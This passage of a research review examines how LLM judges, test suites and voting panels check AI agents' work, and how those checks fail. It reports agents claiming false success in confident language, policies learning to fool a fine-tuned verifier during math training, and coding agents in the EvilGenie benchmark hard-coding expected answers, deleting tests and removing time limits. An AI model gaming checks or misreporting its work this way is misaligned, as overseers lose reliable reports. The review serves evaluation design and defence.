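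Removing the reasoning closes off this route, but the judges then recognised fewer real successes, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. Removal and strong warnings together show the same pattern across judges. The share of failure verdicts that the rewriting reversed fell by up to 30% to 40% in relative terms, while the false-fail rate rose by 10 to 20 points. The remedies seem mainly to make judges stricter, without making them much better at telling real progress from claimed progress.

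How much accuracy a judge loses without the agent's reasoning may depend on the setting. In the phone-agent study, adding the reasoning to three screenshots improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 1.7 points and did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-72B's. An evaluator with good screenshots may lose little accuracy by dropping the reasoning, and can check by scoring the same labelled runs with and without it.

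These results show what judges can be led to accept, but they don't measure how often agents mislead them. A second model deliberately rewrote the reasoning, and all nine judges are earlier-generation models.

### Error rates on fixed sets of outputs

The usual way to measure a judge's accuracy is to give it outputs with known labels and count its mistakes. The error rates depend heavily on which outputs it is given.

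Pan and colleagues built *RubricEval* from 3,486 judgements, each on whether a model's reply meets one criterion. Four models first assessed whole lists of criteria, and the researchers dropped any criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then reconsidered the disputed criteria individually, and those they now agreed on became the easy subset. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments and decided. The 1,452 judgements on which both agreed became the hard subset.

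The study tested 12 of its 18 judges on the hard subset and the other six only on the easy subset. Balanced accuracy on the hard subset ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks had used as their judge, scored 55.97% on the hard subset and 84.41% on the easy one.

The top scorer, o3, had helped to set the labels, which partly explains its lead, though Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.04% without that advantage. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The selection discarded criteria on which models readily agreed, so the low scores apply to disputed cases. On a separate set that people had labelled, unanimous verdicts from the four models were right 96.6% of the time.

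The judges were also weak at checking format and structure, so Pan and colleagues suggest using rules for these. This matches the earlier advice to use coded checks first.

*RubricEval* tests written replies, while *AgentRewardBench* compared 12 judges with experts on over 1,300 web-agent runs. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. Coded checks instead rejected many successful runs.

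*AgentHorizon*, from the same lead author, is a harder and more recent test. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of closely related requests on desktop computers. Each recording makes a good example when matched with its own request and a bad one when matched with the other. In one bad example, the request is for a logo with a triangle, and the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as asked. The benchmark has 523 good and 850 bad examples, with a median length of 121 steps.

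Eleven models served as judges. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the 528 hardest items, with 80.9% balanced accuracy. These items were selected because three open-weight models did badly on them. Balanced accuracy combines false positive and false negative rates, which differ sharply between judges.

| Judge | False-pass rate, hard items | False-fail rate, hard items | Balanced accuracy, easier items |
|---|---|---|---|
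| GPT-5.5, with tools | 10.0% | 28.2% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 10.3% | 34.4% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 24.6% | 23.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 38.5% | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, without tools | 56.1% | 4.8% | 92.7% |

These rates include a few cases where the judge gave no valid verdict, which Lù and colleagues counted as errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 27B have similar balanced accuracy on the hard items (76.0% and 77.6%) but would behave very differently in a stack. If the rates carried over to the 100 rounding fixes from the earlier example, Qwen 3.6 27B would accept about 15 of the 40 bad fixes and reject 4 of the 60 good ones. GPT-5.5 would accept 4 bad fixes and reject 17 good ones.

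Unwanted side effects were the hardest failures to identify. In one example, the person completed the project work but posted the update to a company-wide channel, which the paired request had not asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run. A judge that looks for the requested result will find it in such a run, so it has to check separately whether anything else happened.

The bad examples in *AgentHorizon* are all coherent human work that answers a slightly different request. Real agents also crash, loop and stop halfway, and those failures should be easier to spot. The rates above therefore apply to near misses, and an evaluator should not expect the same rates on an ordinary mix of agent runs.

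*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) comes closer to the rounding example, because its judges assessed code that agents had written to convert neuroscience data. The best balanced accuracy was 76%. The judges caught most of the mistakes human reviewers had found but also flagged a lot of acceptable work. Their ratings correlated at only about 0.7 to 0.8 from one run to the next, and the judges agreed with each other more closely than with the humans.

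Judges have been much more accurate on narrow criteria with clear answers. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) validated its judge of financial spreadsheets on 109 criteria. For each, the experimenters prepared a clean spreadsheet and another with a deliberate violation that was unambiguous but not obvious. Over three runs on all 218 examples, the judge had a false-pass rate of 3.4% and a false-fail rate of 0.31%. *iPrefBench* (2026) compared its judge with human annotators on 100 phone-agent runs and found 95.7% agreement on individual criteria and 97.0% on whole tasks.

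These results are compatible with the poor ones, because a judge can be very reliable at checking whether a spreadsheet meets a specific requirement but unreliable at deciding whether 121 steps of plausible work satisfied a request. People find such cases difficult too. In the phone-agent study, pairs of annotators initially agreed on 88.4% of runs.

### Tone, length and model family

Random mistakes tend to average out over many runs, but bias doesn't, because it favours the same kind of output every time. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task when the database showed otherwise. Five judges had to distinguish about 95 of these false successes from about 105 real ones. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to be a failure than a random real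 success. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge read | Best score among the judges |
|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.576 |
| Transcript without the agent's closing message | 0.640 |
| User requests and tool outputs only | 0.605 |
| Transcript with the full task specification | 0.632 |

Advani blames the judges' errors on confident language. Three of the judges, scoring the likelihood of failure from 0 to 1, gave transcripts that claimed success scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than transcripts that admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an agent that says it could not do the job is usually right. Removing the closing message helped only slightly, so confident language cannot be the only cause.

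A pilot in *Gaming the Judge* gives cleaner evidence about tone. Two agents attempted 50 web tasks and had almost the same true success rate, but one described its progress more confidently. GLM-4.1V overestimated that agent's success rate by 19.6 points, and GPT-4o by 22.9.

Advani's transcripts contained signs of failure that the judges mostly missed. A simple statistical classifier, trained on word frequencies in labelled examples, scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges in this comparison were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

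The current evidence on length is weaker. Advani gave three judges only the sequence of calls that coding agents had made to personal apps, and none scored above 0.54. The proposed explanation is that the judges took longer and more complex sequences as a sign of completion. That fits the hardest tasks, where false successes had more calls than honest failures (51 against 34 on average). But on the easiest tasks false successes had fewer calls (23 against 37), so a preference for length should have helped the judges there.

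A judge might also favour agents built on its own model family. Earlier research found that models tend to prefer their own writing, but in *iOSWorld*, sharing a family with the agent neither improved a judge's agreement with people nor obviously reduced it. On 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, judges from the same family agreed with people no better than other judges did. On 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from OpenAI's own family. These samples are small, and overall agreement can hide a bias if a judge makes more errors in favour of agents from its own family and fewer against them.

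### Repeating and dividing the judgement

Better use of the same model can make a judge noticeably more accurate. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, start from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely score. Their method averages over all of them:

score = sum over all levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

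Suppose a judge gives one run a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and gives another run a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 4. An ordinary judge would give both runs a 5. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.6 and 4.9, so the second run ranks higher. The method also repeats each judgement several times and, for coding tasks, scores three criteria separately: whether the run meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. The final score is the mean over all repetitions and criteria.

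Kwok and colleagues tested each part on pairs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs, one that had solved a task and one that had failed it. They counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the successful run higher.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 repetitions instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The gains carry over to choosing among an agent's attempts. With five GPT-5.5 runs per task, picking one at random solved 83.1% of the tasks, and letting Gemini 2.5 Flash pick solved 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the judge achieved just over a third of the possible improvement. This is a good result for a judge much weaker than the agent it assessed. On SWE-bench Verified, with three runs from different models, selection raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect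 selector would have reached 84.4%.

Choosing the better of two runs is easier than deciding whether a run is good enough, because the judge only has to get the order right. But the best run can still be a bad fix, for example if every run special-cases the tests, so a stack that must accept or reject a single output also needs a threshold.

Kwok and colleagues describe a more basic limit of repetition. Averaging *K* independent judgements divides the random variation (the variance) by *K* but leaves any bias unchanged. In their data, the gains levelled off as repetitions increased because the remaining errors on hard cases tended to be in the same direction. Im's customer-service judge is an extreme case. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would have changed almost nothing, including its approval of the forbidden cancellation.

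Splitting the question into separate criteria can help when repeating it does not, because it changes what the judge looks for. A judge that overlooks the table in the rounding fix will probably overlook it again if given the same prompt. It is more likely to find the table if one criterion is whether the new code contains any of the amounts used in the tests.

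## How the verdicts are combined

The rule for combining the judge's verdict with the results of the coded checks determines how much harm a mistake by either can do. This matters most when an agent can fool the judge, because a fooled judge does far more harm under some rules than others.

### Four combination rules

A stack with a test suite and one judge, each of which returns pass or fail, can combine their verdicts in four main ways. A gate accepts only what both layers pass, while an override accepts what either of them passes. With an override, the tests usually run first, and the judge looks only at what they rejected. A weighted sum adds up the verdicts, as a rubric adds up its criteria, and compares the total with a pass mark. With escalation, the stack uses the layers' verdict when they agree and sends the case to a person when they disagree.

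Suppose the stack in the rounding example includes a hidden test with the amount 0.625 and a judge that reads only the agent's report. The agent's fix fails the test, but the judge believes the report and approves the fix. A gate rejects the fix, while an override accepts it because the judge's approval is enough. Escalation sends it to a person, and under a weighted sum the result depends on the weights.

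### From error rates to accepted outputs

Someone who relies on a stack mostly wants to know how many of the accepted outputs are bad. Let *b* be the share of all outputs that are bad, *f* the stack's false-pass rate and *g* its false-fail rate. The stack accepts a share *b* × *f* of all outputs wrongly and a share (1 − *b*) × (1 − *g*) rightly, so

share of bad outputs among those accepted = *bf* ÷ (*bf* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*))

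The calculation is simpler with ratios. The ratio of bad to good outputs among those accepted is the ratio before checking multiplied by *f* ÷ (1 − *g*). A small multiplier means that the check accepts a much smaller share of the bad outputs than of the good ones, and a multiplier of 1 means that it accepts the same share of both.

To calculate *f* and *g* for a whole stack, we assume for now that the layers err independently, so knowing whether the tests are wrong about a run doesn't help predict whether the judge is wrong. We write the tests' rates with a subscript *t* and the judge's with a subscript *j*.

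| Rule | False-pass rate of the stack | False-fail rate of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | *f*ₜ × *f*ⱼ | 1 − (1 − *g*ₜ)(1 − *g*ⱼ) |
| Override | 1 − (1 − *f*ₜ)(1 − *f*ⱼ) | *g*ₜ × *g*ⱼ |

A gate multiplies the false-pass rates, which makes the combined rate smaller, but it accumulates false fails. An override does the opposite, lowering the false-fail rate but accumulating false passes.

If 200 of 1,000 runs are bad, tests with a 30% false-pass rate and a 5% false-fail rate accept 60 bad runs and 760 good ones, so 7.3% of the accepted runs are bad. The judge has a 20% false-pass rate and a 10% false-fail rate. Under a gate, it passes 12 of those 60 bad runs and 684 of the 760 good ones, which reduces the share of bad runs among those accepted to 1.7%.

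Suppose the agent then learns to fool the judge, and the judge's false-pass rate rises to 90% while its false-fail rate stays at 10%. The table compares the rules before and after this change, assuming that the person who handles escalated cases never makes a mistake.

| Rule | Accepted, working judge | Share bad | Accepted, fooled judge | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 60 bad, 760 good | 7.3% | 60 bad, 760 good | 7.3% |
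| Judge alone | 40 bad, 720 good | 5.3% | 180 bad, 720 good | 20.0% |
| Gate | 12 bad, 684 good | 1.7% | 54 bad, 684 good | 7.3% |
| Override | 88 bad, 796 good | 10.0% | 186 bad, 796 good | 18.9% |
| Escalation of disagreements | 12 bad, 796 good | 1.5% | 54 bad, 796 good | 6.4% |

With the fooled judge, 7.3% of the runs the gate accepts are bad, the same as with the tests alone. The judge now accepts 90% of bad runs and 90% of good ones, so its multiplier is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 and its verdict carries no information. It still rejects 76 good runs that the tests accepted. If it accepted every bad run, 8.1% of the runs the gate accepts would be bad, slightly more than with the tests alone. But the gate can never accept more than the 60 bad runs that the tests accept, whatever the judge does.

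Under an override, the judge can accept runs that the tests rejected, so the tests no longer limit how many bad runs get through. The fooled judge accepts 126 of the 140 bad runs that the tests caught. With the 60 that the tests missed, the stack accepts 186 of the 200. A fooled judge used as a gate adds little protection, but it can't reverse the tests' rejections.

Even with the working judge, this override is a poor tradeoff. It accepts 36 of the 40 good runs that the tests had rejected, but also 28 of the bad ones. The tradeoff would be much better if the tests seldom accepted bad work and often rejected good work, because then most of the runs that the judge rechecks would be good.

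Escalation gives the best figures in the table, but a person has to review 188 runs with the working judge and 244 with the fooled judge. The 54 bad runs that still get through never reach the person, because the tests and the judge both passed them. The extra workload can still serve as a warning. Runs that fail the tests but pass the judge rise from 64 to 162, and an evaluator who tracks that number could notice the change without knowing which runs are bad.

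All these figures are for a single attempt per task, with properly measured error rates. An agent that can retry until the combined checks and judges accept its work has more chances to exploit the same weaknesses.

### How a weighted sum can hide an override

With two pass-or-fail verdicts, a weighted sum always reduces to one of the simpler rules. If the tests have a weight of 0.4 and the judge 0.6, a pass mark of 0.7 requires both to approve, so the sum is a gate. With a pass mark of 0.6, the judge's approval is enough and the tests have no influence. The fooled judge would then admit 180 bad runs and 720 good ones, so 20% of admitted runs would be bad, a higher share than under the override. With a pass mark of 0.4, either verdict is enough, and the sum is an override. A designer who lowers the pass mark slightly because too much good work fails may not realise that the tests no longer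 affect the result.

When scores are graded, a generous judge can make up for many failed tests. Suppose the test score is the share of tests passed, the two layers have equal weights and the pass mark is 0.7. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this rule would be a gate, because an output would have to pass both layers. With graded scores, an output that passes only 40% of the tests can still be accepted if the judge gives it full marks, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The total alone doesn't show that this has happened.

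The remedy is to require a pass from the tests before computing the sum, as with a compulsory criterion in a rubric. The judge's score can then rank or reject whatever passed the tests, but it cannot reinstate anything that failed them.

### Overrides in mathematical training

Overrides exist because a gate cannot fix a false fail. Adding a second layer to a gate can only reject more answers, so it doesn't help when a coded check rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. Checkers of math answers have this weakness, and the best evidence on overrides comes from training language models to solve math problems.

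*From Accuracy to Robustness* first measured coded checkers, which use written rules to compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. On mathematical questions, more than 98% of the answers that the three checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers, depending on the checker and the dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which tend to solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

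The experimenters then added a small language model as a judge to recheck only the rejected answers. The judge saw the reference answer, so it only had to decide whether the two answers were equivalent. On questions from the DeepScaleR dataset, the share of correct answers that the stack accepted rose from 93.5% to 96.8%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose less, from 0.5% to 1.4%.

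A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this stack as its reward averaged 57.3% on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Training with the stack took 25.7% longer. The gain persisted with more training, so the rule-only run was not just slower to reach the same level.

Fine-tuning the judge on labelled answers improved it by the usual measures. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of training the model with this judge, the reward shot up while the model's real performance fell. GPT-4o, an independent grader that agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples, gave the model lower and lower marks. The model had learned to produce outputs that the judge accepted although they did not answer the question.

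The same happened on two other sets of questions. The table compares the rules alone with two overrides, one using an open model called general-verifier, which showed no sign of being exploited, and the other using the fine-tuned judge. Each score is the highest the trained model reached.

| Training questions | Correct answers the rules accepted | Rules alone | Override with general-verifier | Override with the exploited judge |
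|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 94% | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 88% | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | 47% | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The first two rows show averages over the six mathematical benchmarks, and the third shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model trained with the exploited override scored slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond than the 36.4 it scored before training.

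These runs closely match the arithmetic for an override whose judge is fooled. The judge saw an answer only after the rules had rejected it, so the rules had caught every exploit that earned a reward. A gate would have given those outputs no reward. But it would also have kept all the rules' false fails, and on the science questions the rules failed more than half of the correct answers.

The problem did not appear when the experimenters repeated the DeepScaleR run with xVerify, a model trained to return a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The reward stayed within 0.004 of the independent grade throughout. They suggest that an output can sway a judge by steering its written reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features. This was one run with one such judge, so it supports the advice but doesn't confirm the explanation.

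The original, untuned judge can also be fooled, even though nothing exploited it during training. When the experimenters tested it with deliberately misleading answers, it accepted between 5% and 26% of each of the six kinds they highlight. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover how to fool it.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built almost the same override and studied why false fails do so much harm. They generated answers to a large collection of mathematical problems and took the 226,000 that a common rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases confirmed 199.

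In the training method that Xu and colleagues used, the model answers each question eight times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all eight answers score zero, the model learns nothing from the question. Early in training, the rules marked all eight answers wrong for 50% of the questions, but only 35% still had no correct answer after language models relabelled them. By failing correct answers, the rules were removing many of the hardest questions, which are also the most useful.

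TinyV is a small judge that rechecks rejected answers and returns a verdict without written reasoning. Training with it took 6% longer. On HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, it raised one model's score from 58.6% to 68.7% and another's from 62.7% to 69.1%. Their averages over four benchmarks, including HardVerify-Math, rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points. The first model's average over the other three barely changed. That may be partly because those three were graded by a rule-based checker, which would reject correct answers in unusual forms.

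Both studies found average gains of about 2 to 3 points, but each study's setting favoured the override. Xu and colleagues trained on questions selected because the rules produced false fails on them. Their main results also track benchmark accuracy, whereas the hacking in the other study was found by comparing the reward with an independent grade. The model trained with TinyV stayed ahead of the rule-only model for almost the whole run, so it probably did not collapse, but less severe hacking could have gone unnoticed.

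*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports the idea that a judge's value depends on the questions. It reports training models with both kinds of checker and finds that a strong model-based one matters most when the answers are hard to verify. For plain numerical answers, the rules leave few errors for a judge to correct.

Letting the judge override a failed check is harder to justify for coding agents than for mathematical answers. In mathematics, the judge has the reference answer and decides a narrow question. To overrule a failed coding test, it has to decide whether the test is wrong, which is a much more open question, and the agent may argue in its report that it is. Many faults in coding benchmarks do make correct work fail, but sending suspect failures to a person, or repairing the test, keeps the protection that the tests provide.

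### When the tests and the judge miss the same runs

The worked example assumed that the tests and the judge err independently, but in practice they may not. Both easily catch a program that crashes. The bad runs that pass the tests are mostly near misses, and judges do much worse on near misses than on obvious failures.

In the example, the working judge accepts 40 of the 200 bad runs, and the tests accept 60. If their errors are independent, 12 bad runs pass both, and 1.7% of the runs the gate accepts are bad. In the worst case, the tests also accept all 40 of the bad runs that the judge accepts. The gate then accepts 40 bad runs and 684 good ones, so 5.5% of the runs it accepts are bad, even though neither layer's error rate has changed. Anyone evaluating a judge for a gate should therefore measure its false-pass rate on bad runs that have already passed the tests, because its rate on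 all bad runs can be much lower.

The judge may also make the same errors as the tests because it sees their results. Many evaluators include these in the transcript, and a judge may take a full set of passes as proof that the work is good. If it always followed the tests, the gate would accept the same 60 bad runs and 760 good ones as the tests alone. If it followed them half the time and assessed the other half independently, the gate would accept 36 bad runs and 722 good ones, so 4.7% of the runs it accepted would be bad. Under an override, a judge that always followed the tests would have no effect, since it would confirm every rejection.

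The override experiments cannot show how strongly judges tend to follow the test results they see. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the judge's prompt contained the reference answer and the model's answer, and sometimes the question, but not the rules' verdict. Xu and colleagues gave their judge much the same information. An evaluator could measure this tendency by giving a judge the same labelled runs with and without the test results.

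### Why several judges count as fewer

A common response to an unreliable judge is to use several and take a majority vote. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if voters are right more often than not and err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Judges built on similar models do not err independently, and a simple formula gives the resulting loss of reliability.

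Record each judge's result on an item as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. If each of *k* judges has the same variance *v* and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, the variance of their average is (*v* ÷ *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The average of *n* independent judges would have a variance of *v* ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

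A panel of *k* judges counts as *k* votes if the judges are uncorrelated and as one vote if they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation *r* is in between, the panel counts as at most 1 ÷ *r* votes, however many judges it has.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

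All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with well over 99.9% for independent judges.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using other established methods of combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

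Ambiguous items explain only part of why the judges agreed on errors. On 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem either, because the three most correlated pairs each paired judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the panel's value to 1.94 votes.

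Correlated errors similarly weaken a stack that requires every judge to approve. Suppose we add a second judge with the same error rates to the gate in the worked example. If the two judges were independent, both would accept 4% of bad runs, and the gate would let through about 2 of the 60 bad runs that pass the tests. If their errors on bad runs had a correlation of 0.391, both would accept 0.2² + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.3%, and the gate would let through about 6. The second judge would then cut the number of bad runs let through by about half, rather than the four-fifths expected from independent judges.

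Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, extended the measurement to newer models, using judges that chose the better of two replies. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, averaging 92% on 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. In this sample, the more accurate judges shared a larger proportion of their mistakes, even though three different companies had built them.

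Hossain and colleagues warn that a panel's effective number of votes does not predict how accurate its majority vote will be. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and open models had an effective number of 3.83 votes, but on those 400 pairs its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three frontier judges. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

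Hossain and colleagues found that the average measured correlation can also fall while the majority's decisions get worse. This can happen when an output exploits a weakness that only a few of the judges share, because the errors are then concentrated in that group. A low average correlation on ordinary outputs therefore gives limited reassurance to an evaluator who fears that an agent will fool the judges.

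A large industrial panel shows that voting can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) check labels on 12,726 product descriptions. A typical label stated whether the description supported a given colour or weight. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, much like Kohli's. But the majority vote was more accurate than any single judge, and it agreed with the final labels on 95.0% of items. That figure is somewhat inflated, because when the panel agreed with the original label, that label usually became final without human review.

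These results are compatible because a low effective number limits the gain from voting without eliminating it. When one judge is much better than the rest, as on one of Kohli's datasets, the others can outvote it on items it gets right, but a vote among judges closer in quality can still cancel some of their separate mistakes. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three model families with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of items, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

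Scarinci and colleagues escalated to an expert only the 1,416 cases (11.1%) in which the panel contradicted the original label, and accepted the rest automatically. To see what this missed, an expert checked 400 of the automatic acceptances and overturned 12. None of the 12 was among the 100 unanimous cases in the sample, but with so few cases, the true error rate for unanimous verdicts could be as high as about 3%. In both studies, unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but how reliable they were depended heavily on the task. An evaluator who lets unanimous verdicts skip human review therefore needs to check a sample of them regularly.

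All three studies used short classification or comparison tasks. Judges that read long agent transcripts may share more errors or fewer, so the vote counts from these studies may not apply to them.

### What a layered verdict guarantees

Combining a stack's error rates into one number can also mislead people into trusting every part of its verdict equally. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) examined 17 papers on "layered" or "hierarchical" checking and found that they used "level" for five different things, such as how finely a check divides the output or what ground truth its verdict rests on. Yin objects that such papers gain undeserved credibility from one another, because a system with many fine-grained layers sounds well grounded even if only a language model's opinion supports it.

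Yin proposes to rank checks only by the source of their ground truth:

- At level 0, the verdict rests on what a language model declares.
- At level 1, it rests on rules taken from the problem itself.
- At level 2, it rests on an independent reference, such as a known answer or the result of running a program.
- At levels 3 and 4, a formal system can also establish that nothing is missing, for one property or for a whole domain.
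- Level 5 would do this for every property, which is impossible.

A second language model does not raise the level, because its errors may have the same source as those of the first.

On this view, a mixed system's level depends on the claim being checked. One system in Yin's review uses the proof checker Lean to verify each step of an argument, but a language model writes the statements that Lean checks. The system therefore reaches level 4 for the claim that a statement is proved, but only level 0 for the claim that the answer to the original question is correct. Combining tests with a judge raises the same problem, because the judge alone supports every claim that the tests do not cover.

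In the worked example, the tests accept 60 of the 200 bad runs. Suppose all 60 are false reports or scope violations, which no test covers, and the other 140 are programming errors, which the tests always catch. With a working judge, the gate has an overall false-pass rate of 12 ÷ 200, or 6%, but it accepts 20% of the false reports and scope violations and none of the programming errors. If the judge is fooled, the overall rate is 27%, while the rate for the failures that only the judge can catch is 90%. The overall rate is lower because it also counts the programming errors, which the tests catch even when the judge is fooled.

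Yin's scale rates what a check guarantees, not how accurate it is, so a level 0 check can still be useful. The working judge in the example guarantees nothing, but it removes four-fifths of the bad runs it evaluates. The scale also needs more testing. Yin developed it alone and assessed 11 of the 17 papers from their abstracts. Language models that applied the scale without seeing Yin's answers agreed with Yin only moderately, and no other person has tried it.

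Yin's own experiments show a source of error that the arithmetic leaves out. On 20 mathematical problems, a language model working alone solved all 20 in each of three runs. A larger system, which split each problem into parts, checked the parts with code and combined the results, solved 16, 15 and 13. The checking code had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the language model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem or changed the answer after the check. A rule for combining verdicts depends on each layer having examined the output that the stack finally accepts, and in a system with several stages someone has to confirm this.

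## What layered checks have caught

To calculate how well layered checks work together, an evaluator needs each layer's error rates on the same runs, and few studies report them. EvilGenie, a November 2025 benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, comes close. They applied three detectors to coding agents' attempts at the same problems, then reviewed by hand every attempt that any detector flagged.

### Held-out tests, edit detection and a judge

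The benchmark uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. For each problem, an agent had ten minutes to work in a folder it could edit, which contained the problem statement, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that runs them. The remaining tests were held out, and nobody told the agent about them.

Nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. When the input is 1, a huge number of pairs qualify, but the tests accept only 20250126 and 1. An agent can hardly pass that test without copying the expected answer. Gabor and colleagues call these nine problems ambiguous and the other 145 unambiguous.

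| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Partial solution, unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the tests after passing, unambiguous problems | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Reward hacking, ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A typical partial solution handled small inputs correctly and printed 0 for all large ones. These agents are at least a generation old, so the comparison of detectors is more useful today than the rates.

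The held-out tests flagged any attempt that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of the 14 attempts they flagged, seven were hacks, three were partial solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. The published breakdown implies that the three agents produced 14 hacks, so the held-out tests caught half of them. Of the seven hacks they missed, three had failed the visible tests too, and four had passed both sets.

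The second detector looked for edited or deleted test files and flagged six attempts, all by Gemini. In five, the agent had deleted the tests after passing them. In the sixth, it had rewritten the test script and removed the time limit, which Gabor and colleagues counted as a hack even though the submitted solution was correct. No agent in this sample got a wrong answer accepted by altering the tests.

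The judge received the problem statement and the final solution file, but not the tests or the transcript. On the unambiguous problems attempted by Codex and Claude Code, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 judges made no errors. The GPT-5 judge was right every time it rated an attempt legitimate that had passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Gabor and colleagues therefore conclude that held-out tests add little to a good judge.

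That conclusion rests on very few cases. Gabor and colleagues count only 12 hacks in the judges' sample, and their published rates imply that four of these were on unambiguous problems. A judge that missed a third of hacks would still catch all four about one time in five. The human reviewers also read only 27 attempts closely and spot-checked some of the others, so a hack that every detector missed would usually have counted as honest work.

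The result also leaves out the ambiguous problems, on which agents hacked most. On those, the GPT-5 judge raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. In both misses, a test had a wrong expected answer and the agent wrote code to match it. The judge could not see the test and took the code for an honest mistake. Giving the judge the tests would probably have helped. Such cases matter in practice because OpenAI found faulty tests in a large share of the problems it reviewed in two widely used benchmarks.

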